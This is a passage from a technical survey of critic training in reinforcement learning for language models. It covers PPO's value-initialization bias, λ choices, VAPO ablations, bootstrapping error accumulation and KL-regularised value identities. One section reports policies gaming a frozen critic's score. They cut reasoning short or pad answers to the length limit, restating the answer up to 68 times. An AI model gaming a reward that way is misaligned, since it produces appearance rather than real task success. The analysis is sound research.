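When value estimates rise from token to token, most one-step errors are positive, so the advantages are too high. Yuan and colleagues call this initialization bias. They measured the largest false advantages on the earliest tokens, and they argue that the policy came to favour those tokens and so wrote shorter answers.

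They describe the bias as accumulating along the answer, but at λ = 0.95 it does not accumulate far. If the value rises by m with each token, the false advantage is

$$m\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = \frac{m}{1-0.95} = 20m$$

The sum covers only about the next 20 tokens, so the bias depends on how steeply the value curve rises near each token. A curve with a constant slope would give almost every token the same false advantage. Early tokens get a larger one only if the curve is steepest at the start.

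A false advantage for early tokens shortens answers only if tokens that end the answer gain more than tokens that continue it. If every possible next token at a prefix gets the same extra advantage, the effects on the policy cancel on average, as with any baseline.

As an invented example, suppose the critic's value rises from −3 to −1 over the first 500 tokens and from −1 to 0 over the next 2,000. The advantage of a token that ends the answer is the reward minus the current value, while the advantage of a token that continues it is only the rise in value over the next 20 tokens or so.

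| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | At token 250 (value −2) | At token 2,000 (value −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| End with a wrong answer | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| End with a correct answer | 3.00 | 1.25 |

At token 250, the estimated advantage of giving up with a wrong answer is 12 times that of continuing to reason. The critic's value for the unfinished text is so low that even a reward of −1 exceeds it. This imbalance disappears at λ = 1, because the advantage of continuing then also includes the full difference between the final reward and the low value. The effect is weaker if the model still writes a long solution after it stops reasoning, because the credit shrinks by 5% per token.

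This mechanism fits what ByteDance saw in later PPO runs, where the model answered without reasoning. Yuan and colleagues did not test the mechanism separately from the general bias towards early tokens.

Fatemi and colleagues instead attribute answer length to averaging the loss over each answer's tokens. At λ = 0.95, the final reward adds about the same total to the token advantages of any long answer, regardless of its exact length. Dividing by the number of tokens therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, much as it does in the original GRPO. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it could never solve, its answers grew longer as the loss fell.

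On its own, this account predicts the opposite of the ByteDance collapse, because most of the policy's answers were wrong and so should have grown longer. But it assumes that a wrong answer scores below the critic's last prediction. That assumption fails if the critic predicts a value below −1 for nearly finished text. Every answer then scores above the prediction, and the averaging favours short answers whether they are right or wrong.

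### How the reward fades on its way back

Yuan and colleagues argue that λ = 0.95 keeps training from quickly correcting the critic's starting values, which makes those values matter more. The correction is slow because of what they call reward signal decay: the final reward's weight in a token's value target shrinks by 5% for every token between them. At a distance of 100 tokens the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and at 1,000 tokens it is practically zero.

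The rest of the weight goes to the critic's predictions for later tokens, and repeated updates can still pass the reward back through them. Suppose the critic starts at zero everywhere and fits its targets exactly in each round. Its value 100 tokens before the end is then 0.6% of the final reward after one round, 44% after five and 97% after ten. The reward moves back about 20 tokens per round, so it takes roughly 50 rounds to cover 1,000 tokens and 400 to cover 8,000.

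Decay therefore slows learning but does not prevent it. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, shows the same pattern in a much simpler task. Q-learning still learned when the reward came 40 steps late, but it took seven times as long as with a 10-step delay and about eight times as long as Monte Carlo learning with the same 40-step delay.

The bad start does more harm on long answers because the critic corrects it slowly. Corrections spread from the end of the answer towards the beginning, so the reward model's low values last longest at the early tokens. The policy is learning from those values in the meantime, and it may stop writing long answers before the critic has learned to value them correctly.

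### Training the critic first

The repaired method, value-calibrated PPO, first trains the critic alone. The fine-tuned model serves as a fixed policy and writes answers, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards with λ = 1, the Monte Carlo target. Yuan and colleagues continue until the critic's error levels off, then start PPO with the saved critic. The error fell quickly at first, which they attribute to the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, then slowly as the critic learned which tokens make success more likely. After this pre-training, the advantages no longer favoured early tokens and the answers kept their length.

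The method also sets λ separately for the critic and the policy. The critic keeps λ = 1 throughout, so the final reward reaches every token's target at full strength. The policy uses a lower λ, which makes its updates less noisy. Yuan and colleagues argue from a derivation that training the critic with a different λ adds no bias to the policy's updates. However, the derivation covers only the value subtracted at the current token, and errors in the values of later tokens still bias the updates.

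The table gives results with at most about 8,000 tokens of context. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests.

| Method | AIME, single attempt (%) | AIME, any of 32 attempts (%) | GPQA (%) | Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| Value-calibrated PPO without separate λ | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
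| Value-calibrated PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |

With 16,000 tokens of context, the repaired method scored 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The two methods scored nearly the same on GPQA and Codeforces, perhaps because most of the training problems were mathematical.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the length of pre-training and compared the policies after 100 steps of PPO.

| Test | 50 steps of critic pre-training | 100 steps | 150 steps |
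|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, single attempt (%) | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts (%) | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA (%) | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces (%) | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

They suspect that the critic overfits after 100 steps. The evidence for this is weak, since only the single-attempt AIME score fell and the other three measures barely changed. The improvement from 50 to 100 steps is more convincing because it appears on all four measures.

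Finally, they kept the critic at λ = 1 and varied the policy's λ:

| Policy λ | Approximate reach in tokens | AIME, single attempt (%) | AIME, any of 32 attempts (%) | GPQA (%) | Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | Whole answer | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The last row matches the run "without separate λ" in the first table on AIME and GPQA and differs only on Codeforces (8.4 and 9.9), so that run seems to have used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, its 12.5-point loss on AIME measures the effect of noisier policy updates, not of reward signal decay in the critic. Testing the effect of decay would require training the pre-trained critic with λ = 0.95 during PPO, and the paper reports no such run. The evidence that a bad starting critic causes the collapse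 is much stronger than the evidence for decay.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, got the opposite result: with λ = 0.95, reward rose more slowly than with λ = 1, and answer length became unstable. They averaged each policy update over 8,192 answers, which removes much of the noise from λ = 1. Their critic also started from the base model with a random value head and no separate pre-training, so its early predictions were a poor basis for bootstrapping. A lower λ probably helps only once the critic is fairly accurate.

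The critic's start matters outside mathematics too: in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), an untrained critic made a phone-operating agent collapse at once.

### A λ that depends on length

A fixed λ treats short and long answers very differently. At 0.95, the advantages in a 50-token answer depend heavily on the final reward, while those in a 5,000-token answer depend almost entirely on the critic. *VAPO* (2025), ByteDance's follow-up from April, therefore sets the policy's λ separately for each answer:

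$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

Here l is the answer's length in tokens and α is 0.05. The reach of the advantage, 1/(1 − λ), equals αl, or 5% of the answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, λ is 0.8 and the reach is 5 tokens. For 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.98 and the reach is 50, and for 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998 and the reach is 500.

Even with this rule, the final reward's direct weight at the first token of any long answer is only about e^(−1/α), which is two billionths at α = 0.05. Only the last part of the answer gets much direct signal from the reward. The rest still depends on the critic, which makes the critic's pre-training even more important.

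Qwen2.5-32B, trained with VAPO without any prior fine-tuning, scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model had scored 50% with DAPO, a critic-free method derived from GRPO. VAPO reached DAPO's score in 60% as many update steps, and three repeated runs peaked at 60–61% without crashing.

VAPO changed plain PPO in seven ways, and the paper reports the score after removing each one:

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
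|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pre-training | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without several answers per prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Removing critic pre-training did by far the most damage, and the answers collapsed as they had under plain PPO. Using the same λ for the policy and the critic, instead of separate values, lost 27 points. The paper attributes this loss to reward signal decay, which suggests that the critic's λ was below 1 in that run. If so, the run would be the test missing from the earlier work, but the paper does not say which λ the critic used.

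VAPO differs from DAPO in more than its use of a critic. It also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which does not involve the critic. Without this imitation training, VAPO's lead over DAPO shrinks from 10 points to 4.

In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied the same remedies to models with up to 397 billion parameters. They found that a fixed initial policy produces too few long, correct answers for the critic to learn from. A critic trained only on that policy's answers could easily learn to associate length with failure, so they pre-trained it on answers from several policies of different strength.

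Shen and colleagues also found that the new value head receives much larger gradients than the rest of the critic. Training code usually scales down the whole gradient when its size exceeds a limit, so the head's large gradients also shrank the updates to the transformer underneath. They start the head with very small weights and raise the limit from 1 to 10.

Another method keeps VAPO's formula but sets α to 1.5. This raises the final reward's direct weight at the first token to about 0.51, so the policy relies much more on observed rewards. With several answers per prompt, a 35-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 80.5% on seven tests, compared with 76.4% for a modern variant of GRPO. At 397 billion parameters, the averages on five tests were 87.3% for this method and 85.1% for the GRPO variant.

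### Policy updates as a rival explanation

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Unlocking the Critic* that the critic is to blame. They call its instability "largely an optimization artifact" and attribute it to policy updates that are too large and too noisy. To fix this, they collect a large batch of answers, make only one policy update from it and then discard the batch.

They reviewed 74 of their own training runs on mathematics, each at least 60 steps long. A run counted as failed if the policy's entropy fell below 0.35 times or rose above 1.8 times its starting value. Of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with a single update. None of those 8 used ordinary PPO with a reward from an answer checker. All 25 single-update runs with 1,024 answers per batch stayed stable.

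Li and colleagues acknowledge that the runs also differed in starting policy, length limit, clipping and reward, and they checked some of these differences. Runs with several updates failed from three different starting policies, including all eight that used the same clipping as the final recipe. But the large-batch, single-update group also contained the runs with the final, better reward, so it is unclear from the review how much of the stability came from the number of updates alone.

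The experiments by Li and colleagues did not reproduce the conditions of the ByteDance collapse. In their supervised PPO recipe, the critic started from the fine-tuned language model, trained alone for 30 steps and used λ = 1. At λ = 1 a bad critic does not bias the updates, so initialization bias could not have shortened the answers. They also measured failure by entropy, not length. They found a real weakness of PPO, but it may not be the one Yuan and colleagues found.

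VAPO's ablation separates the two explanations better. VAPO divided each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 policy updates, yet the full method did not crash in repeated runs. Without critic pre-training, the same setup collapsed and AIME accuracy fell from 60% to 11%. The number of updates per batch cannot explain that difference. However, each update averaged over 512 answers, while many of the failed runs of Li and colleagues averaged over only 32, so noise may matter more than the number of updates. Shen and colleagues also sustained training, with eight updates per batch. None of these studies tried a critic copied from a reward model at λ = 0.95 with a single large-batch update, which would show whether fewer, less noisy updates can prevent the collapse in length.

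PPO can collapse even when it trains on fresh data and the critic gets a short warm-up. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained 9-billion-parameter models only on answers from the current policy, after training the critic alone for 30 steps. On programming problems with a 32,768-token limit, plain PPO's reward still collapsed repeatedly.

Dropping truncated answers (those that hit the length limit) from training, a common remedy for noisy rewards, made the outputs worse. When Zhou and colleagues dropped them for both the policy and the critic, the average reward of finished answers rose, but almost every answer eventually hit the limit. Without truncated answers, the critic predicts only the average reward of finished answers, and the policy learns to maximize that average.

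Suppose truncated answers earn 0. A policy that finishes 90% of its answers and averages 0.5 on them earns 0.45 overall. A policy that finishes 10% and averages 0.8 on them earns only 0.08, but this kind of training pushes the model toward the second policy.

Zhou and colleagues therefore keep truncated answers in the critic's training and drop them only from the policy's. This helped, but reward still fell sharply during training. They traced the remaining instability to prompts whose rewards vary widely, which produce large gradients and can dominate the critic's updates. Their method gives these prompts less weight and uses somewhat smaller batches for the critic. It was the only method compared that stayed stable on all three types of task, which were programming, mathematics and search. The comparison included VAPO without its imitation of correct answers. Each curve came from a single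 run, but the results show that changing the critic's training can stabilize PPO even when the policy learns only from fresh answers.

*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Li et al., 2025) shows that the critic does not cause every collapse. GRPO, which has no critic, became unstable even on fresh data, and ordinary clipping did not prevent it from collapsing on reused data. But the best evidence still suggests that the critic's initialization caused answers to shorten in the 2025 PPO runs.

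### A frozen critic as the reward

Li and colleagues think a well-trained critic is accurate enough to replace the answer checker. Their method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization, takes a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run and freezes the critic. The policy then continues to train with the critic's prediction at the last token as its only reward. The critic also supplies the baseline for the advantages.

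The critic's raw prediction is a risky reward because it depends on length. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. The policy learned to stop reasoning because this trained critic undervalued long text, just as it did with the reward-model critic of 2025, which undervalued unfinished text.

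The final method subtracts an estimate of the length effect from the score, then uses a threshold to convert the result to 1 or 0. On the 512 answers that Li and colleagues used to fit the length correction and the threshold, this reward agreed with the checker 93.4% of the time. After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for PPO with a checker and 40.0% for the starting policy. Since PPO with a checker gained only 1.8 points, this is a weak test of whether the critic can replace the checker. Training took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388, but the initial PPO run that produced the critic had already taken about 900.

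The threshold was essential. With the length correction but no threshold, accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from about 21% to 29.2%, higher than in any run with a checker. It then fell to 16.2% as the answers grew longer, until nearly all of them reached the length limit. By then, the model was stating its answer 68 times per response, up from about twice at the start. The threshold removes the incentive to keep raising the score, because answers that pass earn nothing more for scoring higher.

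## How bootstrapping errors grow with the number of steps, 2025

ByteDance's critic started with bad values, but on a long enough task, bootstrapping can also turn good initial values into bad ones. Seohong Park of the University of California, Berkeley, made this case against Q-learning in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025). Each training target contains the error of the next estimate, and these errors add up back to the start of the task. Park put the practical limit at roughly 100 meaningful decisions and doubted that more data or larger models would raise it much. Next-word prediction avoids the problem because its targets are words that somebody wrote.

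Some of the essay's evidence is historical. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning, from Go programs to reasoning models, relied on fresh data from the current policy, and Park knew of no success on that scale for one-step Q-learning. That pattern may only reflect what developers chose to try, so the essay's argument depends more on the mathematics and controlled experiments.

### Adding up the errors

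Take an answer of H tokens with no discount, written by a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Training never fits the critic perfectly, so at each step t a gap remains between its estimate and the one-step target:

$$e_t = Q_t - (r_t + Q_{t+1})$$

The true values have no such gap. Subtracting their equation from this one shows that the critic's error at step t equals the gap at t plus the error at step t + 1. After the last token there is nothing left to estimate, so the error there is zero. The error at the start is therefore the sum of all the gaps:

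$$\text{error}_0 = e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{H-1}$$

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that this holds exactly, for any critic at any point in training. If no gap is larger than ε, the error at the start of an H-step sequence can reach Hε. An n-step target uses the observed rewards of the next n steps, then the critic's estimate, so the chain has H/n links and the largest possible error falls to (H/n)ε.

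With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 tokens, the limit on the error is 100 for one-step targets, which is too large to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1. For 1,000-step targets, the limit is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

These are worst cases, in which every gap has the same sign. Gaps of opposite sign cancel, so if the gaps are independent and average zero, the typical error grows only with the square root of the number of links, to 1.0 for one-step targets and about 0.03 for 1,000-step targets. But gaps can easily share the same sign. Xu and colleagues give the example of a critic that pulls all its values slightly towards zero on a task where every reward is negative, which makes every gap positive.

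Even the milder case is bad for one-step targets, because an error of 1.0 covers the whole range of the reward. Yet the average squared error in the training log would look excellent, at 0.0001. Restricting the critic's output to between 0 and 1 would force the gaps to cancel enough to keep the error below 1, but the early values could still be useless.

A discount factor γ below 1 limits the accumulated error, because each error shrinks with every step it is carried back. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the total is at most ε/(1 − γ), however long the answer is. With ε = 0.01, that limit is 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. But the discount shrinks distant rewards just as much, and language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which removes the limit.

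Longer targets have their own cost when the data come from a different policy. If a good token was followed by a blunder, an n-step target blames the good token for it. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start:

$$\frac{H}{n}\,L + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

Here L is the average squared gap, and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions under the policy that the critic is meant to evaluate. Suppose L is 0.0001 and each recorded token lowers expected reward by 0.00001 on average. Over 10,000 tokens, the typical error is 1.0 with one-step targets and about 0.1 with 1,000-step targets, and almost all of the 0.1 comes from the recorded mistakes. If each recorded token lowered expected reward by ten times as much, the 1,000-step targets would be no better than the one-step ones.

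### When estimates diverge

Accumulated errors are still finite, but combining neural networks, bootstrapping and off-policy data (the "deadly triad") can also make the value estimates grow without limit.

Bootstrapping is safe if every state-action pair has its own table entry, γ is below 1, and every entry keeps getting updates. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* (2026), a blog post replying to Park, goes through the proof. One full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated rounds lead to the true values from any starting point. A neural network cannot store every value separately, so after each round it can only move to a nearby set of values it can represent. This move can enlarge the errors by more than the update shrank them.

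Suppose a critic has a single weight, w. It values one prefix at w and the prefix one token later at 2w. The reward is 0, so w should be 0, but it starts at 1. If the data contain only the first prefix, its target is the value of the second, which is 2. Training sets w to 2, and the second prefix's value rises to 4, which becomes the next target. After ten rounds, w is 1,024.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth:

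- With a separate number for each prefix, raising the first value leaves the second alone.
- With a Monte Carlo target, the first prefix's target is the observed reward of 0, so w falls to 0.
- With data from the policy itself, the second prefix appears as often as the first and has a target of 0. The best fit to both then multiplies w by 0.4 in each round, and it shrinks towards 0.

A larger network can represent more sets of values, so it usually distorts them less. The blog post notes that this still does not guarantee convergence, even when the critic is a language model.

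Divergence is at least easy to notice, because the values explode. The accumulation that Park described can happen while training looks healthy.

### A lock with thousands of steps

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, looked for this accumulation of bootstrapping errors in a task whose true values they could calculate. The task, a combination lock, has H states in a row and two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. The agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the end. The states have arbitrary binary codes, so the network has to memorize the correct action for each one.

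The experiment compared Q-learning with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, without a discount. Each learner had a dataset that suited it, because the one-step learner did worse on the 64-step learner's data and the 64-step learner could not use single-step data at all.

The two learners had similar training errors, but the one-step learner's value estimates were much further from the true values. The errors in its estimates grew with distance from the end, as the sum of gaps predicts, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. A larger network, a lower learning rate and a slower target network helped little or not at all. The 64-step learner, using the default network, did far better.

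The test favored long targets because the recorded sequences contained no wrong moves. Xu and colleagues repeated it with some wrong moves mixed in. On clean data, the one-step learner's error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states, while the 64-step learner avoided this growth. But when just 12% of the recorded sequences contained a wrong move, the 64-step learner's values became very inaccurate.

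If the gaps stay the same size, a chain eight times longer can have at most eight times the error, so a thousandfold increase means the gaps must have grown too. Values may also have had too little time to spread. At these researchers' usual setting, the target network takes about 200 updates to catch up with the trained one, so a million updates allow about 5,000 steps of spreading, barely enough for 4,096 states. Park and colleagues trained for five million updates, so this is less of a concern in their experiment.

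### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues tested whether more data would solve the problem in practice, using four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, solving a button puzzle in two sizes, and walking a humanoid body through a giant maze. Scripts generated up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The agents had to learn from these recordings alone how to reach any given goal.

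To remove as many other difficulties as they could, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and used recordings that covered the necessary skills. The standard methods generally did well on versions with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, with data from the same kind of script.

None of four standard methods succeeded on all of the full tasks, and all four scored 0% on the eight-cube task even with a billion steps. Three of the methods learned values, and the fourth only imitated the recordings. The researchers then tried to improve one of the value-based methods, an actor-critic algorithm with an added incentive to imitate the data. They tried networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, and a transformer architecture. They also tried a more flexible policy, ten critics instead of two, weight decay, larger batches, training five times as long,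 and different learning rates and target-network update speeds. Some changes helped in the maze, but none worked on all four tasks.

Shortening the chain of decisions helped more broadly. The simplest version changed only the critic's targets, from one step to 25 or 50. The researchers also built a method, SHARSA, that shortens the chain for both the critic and the policy. One network proposes 32 intermediate goals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead, the critic picks the best, and a second network, trained to imitate the data, produces the actions to reach it. The critic learns the value of the recorded behaviour from n-step targets, so its training avoids the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. A variant, double SHARSA, uses a second critic to choose the individual actions.

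The table shows success rates with a billion recorded steps. The maze results are from one million updates into training, and the others are from about five million.

| Method | Eight cubes (%) | 20-button puzzle (%) | 24-button puzzle (%) | Giant maze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, one-step targets | 0 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Actor-critic, n-step targets | 0 | 71 | 36 | 82 |
| Imitation with intermediate goals, no critic | 27 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
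| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 48 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 59 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for Park's argument because they have the same network and form of objective and differ only in the length of the targets. But longer targets also carry rewards back to earlier steps faster, so the gain may not come entirely from smaller accumulated errors.

The cube task fits this explanation less well. Longer targets alone did not help there, and imitation without any critic scored higher than SHARSA. SHARSA reached 36% with 100 million steps of data but scored lower with ten times as much. The main obstacle seems to have been that the policy could not learn such a long sequence of actions without intermediate goals.

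Avoiding bootstrapping altogether was not enough either. Contrastive reinforcement learning, one of the four standard methods, learns values without bootstrapping. It reached 62% in the maze at the same point in training but never scored above 20% on the puzzles.

### Replies and follow-up methods

Nidadala and Guthi (2026) warn in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that short segments can hide the difference between a good policy and a bad one. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 point at each of 11 steps and triggers a penalty of, say, 20 points just after the segment ends. A learner that counts only the rewards within the segment chooses the greedy action and gets −9 points instead of 0. SHARSA's targets are less vulnerable because they add the critic's estimate at the end of the segment, which can include the penalty. For a language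 model, the warning applies most directly to a critic that reads only the latest part of a long text.

Park's own objection to n-step targets is that they shorten the chain only by a constant factor. Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, proposed to split each recorded sequence into two halves and combine their values, then split the halves in the same way. A sequence of 10,000 steps needs about 14 levels of splitting, compared with 10,000 one-step links. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, turned this into an algorithm for reaching goals. If an intermediate state w lies on the shortest path from s to g, the distances add up, so the discounted values multiply:

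$$V(s,g) = V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

On the hardest robot tasks, the method matched n-step learning with the best n for each task, but didn't require choosing n. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes a stricter version that always splits at the midpoint and trains the short segments before the long ones.

Having fewer levels does not guarantee smaller errors. A tree over 10,000 steps still combines two estimates in 9,999 places. If each combination adds an error of the same size and sign to the estimated distance, the total error is about as large as with one-step targets. The method helps more when errors are proportional to segment length, because most segments in the tree are short.

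*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps Q-learning and adds a safeguard. The best possible result from a state cannot be worse than the result of following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. When the critic's values break this rule, a penalty pushes them back. This adds a check across many steps without extra network evaluations. The method did better than both one-step and n-step learning on robot tasks.

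Xu and colleagues vary the length of each target. A target continues through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. On six groups of robot tasks, their method averaged a 74% success rate, compared with 62% for the method of Abraham and colleagues and 49% for the best fixed-length targets.

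In this method, 77% of the targets covered only one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. The average target therefore covered at most 1.5 steps, which shortens the chain by less than a third. The resulting reduction in accumulated error is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The choice of which recorded actions to learn from seems to matter as well as the length of the chain.

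### How much of this applies to text

None of these experiments trained a language model, and text differs from robot control in several ways that affect the argument.

Errors can accumulate even when transitions are deterministic, as they are in text and were in the combination lock. Deterministic transitions do make some remedies safer. For example, the penalties of Abraham and colleagues are unbiased only when the next state is certain. Long targets are also safer when a language model learns from its own fresh outputs, because the bias from recorded mistakes disappears and only noise remains.

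When a single reward comes at the end, only the last estimate has a target free of the critic's own errors. In many tasks that reward lies between 0 and 1, and a critic limited to that range cannot make errors as large as those measured in the longest lock, where true values went down to about −4,000. However, the robot critics were also trained to predict values between 0 and 1, and they still failed on the long tasks.

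A pretrained model probably starts with smaller gaps than a network that has to memorize arbitrary codes, because it already represents similar prefixes in similar ways. But to keep the error at the start of a 10,000-token answer below 0.1 with one-step targets, each gap could be at most 0.00001 in the worst case, or typically 0.001 if the gaps are random.

Q-learning has a further problem with text that does not appear in these control tasks. It estimates the value of the best possible continuation. If a program checks only the final answer, nearly every unfinished solution can still end correctly, because the model could abandon its mistakes and write the right answer. With no discount, the optimal value is then close to 1 almost everywhere, so even a perfect critic would give good and bad tokens nearly the same value. A KL penalty or a value tied to the recorded data avoids this, because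 unlikely recoveries then count for less.

How much bootstrapping errors can build up in a language-model method depends mainly on how often its critic learns from its own predictions. The table shows the worst case for 10,000 tokens, with a gap of 0.01 at each link. Rows with a discount or a λ below 1 give the equivalent number of links, because these settings do not cut the chain at fixed points.

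| How the critic learns | Links | Largest error at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One-step targets, γ = 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| λ = 0.95, γ = 1 | 500 | 5 |
| One-step targets, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 1 |
| One target per turn, 20 turns | 20 | 0.2 |
| Final reward only (λ = 1) | 1 | 0.01 |

Implicit language Q-learning is vulnerable to accumulating errors because it bootstraps at every token, although its discount and short texts limited the buildup in the published experiments. Short sentences largely prevented this problem in the earlier translation critics, and a steep discount prevented it in the dialogue models of 2019.

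PPO with λ = 0.95 for the critic is partly exposed to bootstrapping error. Park's essay says that policy-gradient methods suffer much less than Q-learning because advantage estimation, although noisier, does not strictly use one-step updates. That is true, but 500 links are still far too many for a gap of 0.01.

A critic trained at λ = 1, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero and value-calibrated PPO, does not bootstrap, so the argument does not apply to it. Value-calibrated PPO uses a lower λ for the policy, which lets the critic's errors into the advantages, but those errors do not build up from token to token during the critic's training. The argument also does not apply to GRPO, leave-one-out, VinePPO or QLASS, because none of them trains a critic on its own predictions.

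A critic trained at λ = 1 can still be inaccurate for reasons other than bootstrapping. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that such a critic's errors grew towards the end of the answer, whereas accumulated bootstrapping errors would be largest at the beginning.

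## Using the language model's own probabilities as values, 2021 to 2026

Most critics for language models end in a value head that starts with random weights. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) argue in *Q-SFT* that this discards much of what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining fits the probabilities of tokens, but a new head uses only the internal representation from which those probabilities are computed. Hong and colleagues suspect that this mismatch, along with training targets that keep changing, explains why Q-learning has often done worse than supervised training on language tasks.

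Since 2021, several groups have tried to compute values from the model's own outputs instead. A formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this possible. The formula also allows training without a chain of bootstrapped estimates, but some of these methods still use such a chain, and one also keeps the value head.

### The identity

Suppose the aim is to maximize the final reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. Let V*(s) be the highest total that any policy can expect from a prefix s, counting the penalties still to come. Let Q*(s,a) be the reward for token a plus V* of the next prefix. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the standard derivation of the best policy:

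$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of Q*/β, and V* is the number that makes the results add up to 1. It is a soft maximum of the kind that Ψ-learning used for melodies. Taking logarithms and writing out Q* gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

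The left side needs only the probabilities of two language models. The right side is the reward plus the change in optimal value, which is the token's advantage under this objective. Over a whole answer y to a prompt x, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

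For example, suppose answers are two tokens long, β = 1, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The reference model starts well or badly with probability 0.5 each. It finishes correctly 80% of the time after a good start and 20% after a bad one. The optimal value is 0.62 at the prompt, 0.86 after the good start and 0.30 after the bad one.

| Answer | Log ratio, first token | Log ratio, second token | Sum |
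|---|---|---|---|
| Good start, correct | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Bad start, correct | −0.32 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Good start, wrong | 0.24 | −0.86 | −0.62 |
| Bad start, wrong | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

Training on the sums requires only the observed reward and one value, 0.62. The values 0.86 and 0.30 drop out, so errors can't add up from one value to the next, however long the answer is.

However, the sum for one answer is not enough to determine which token deserves the credit. Both correct answers have a sum of 0.38, although one of them succeeded despite a bad start, and a model that gave each of that answer's tokens 0.19 would satisfy its equation equally well. Only comparing answers determines how the sum is divided between tokens, because the first token must have the same probability whatever follows it. Four answers are enough in this example, but prefixes rarely repeat in long text,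 so the division there depends on how the network generalizes.

The identity also holds only for the optimal policy. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log ratio is zero and carries no information about value.

### Methods that still bootstrap

In *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) used a version without a reference model. They rewarded entropy, which amounts to using a reference that gives every token the same probability. The logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities, serve as Q-values, and V is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

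Besides the instability of bootstrapping when the only reward comes at the end, they objected that each Q-learning update adjusts the value of just one token out of tens of thousands. Their first loss avoids this:

$$\big(r_t + \bar V(s_{t+1}) - \bar V(s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big)^2$$

The bar marks a target network. The gradient passes through the token's probability, which depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so one update adjusts them all. This loss still bootstraps. A second loss sums the equation from position t to the end, where R is the final reward:

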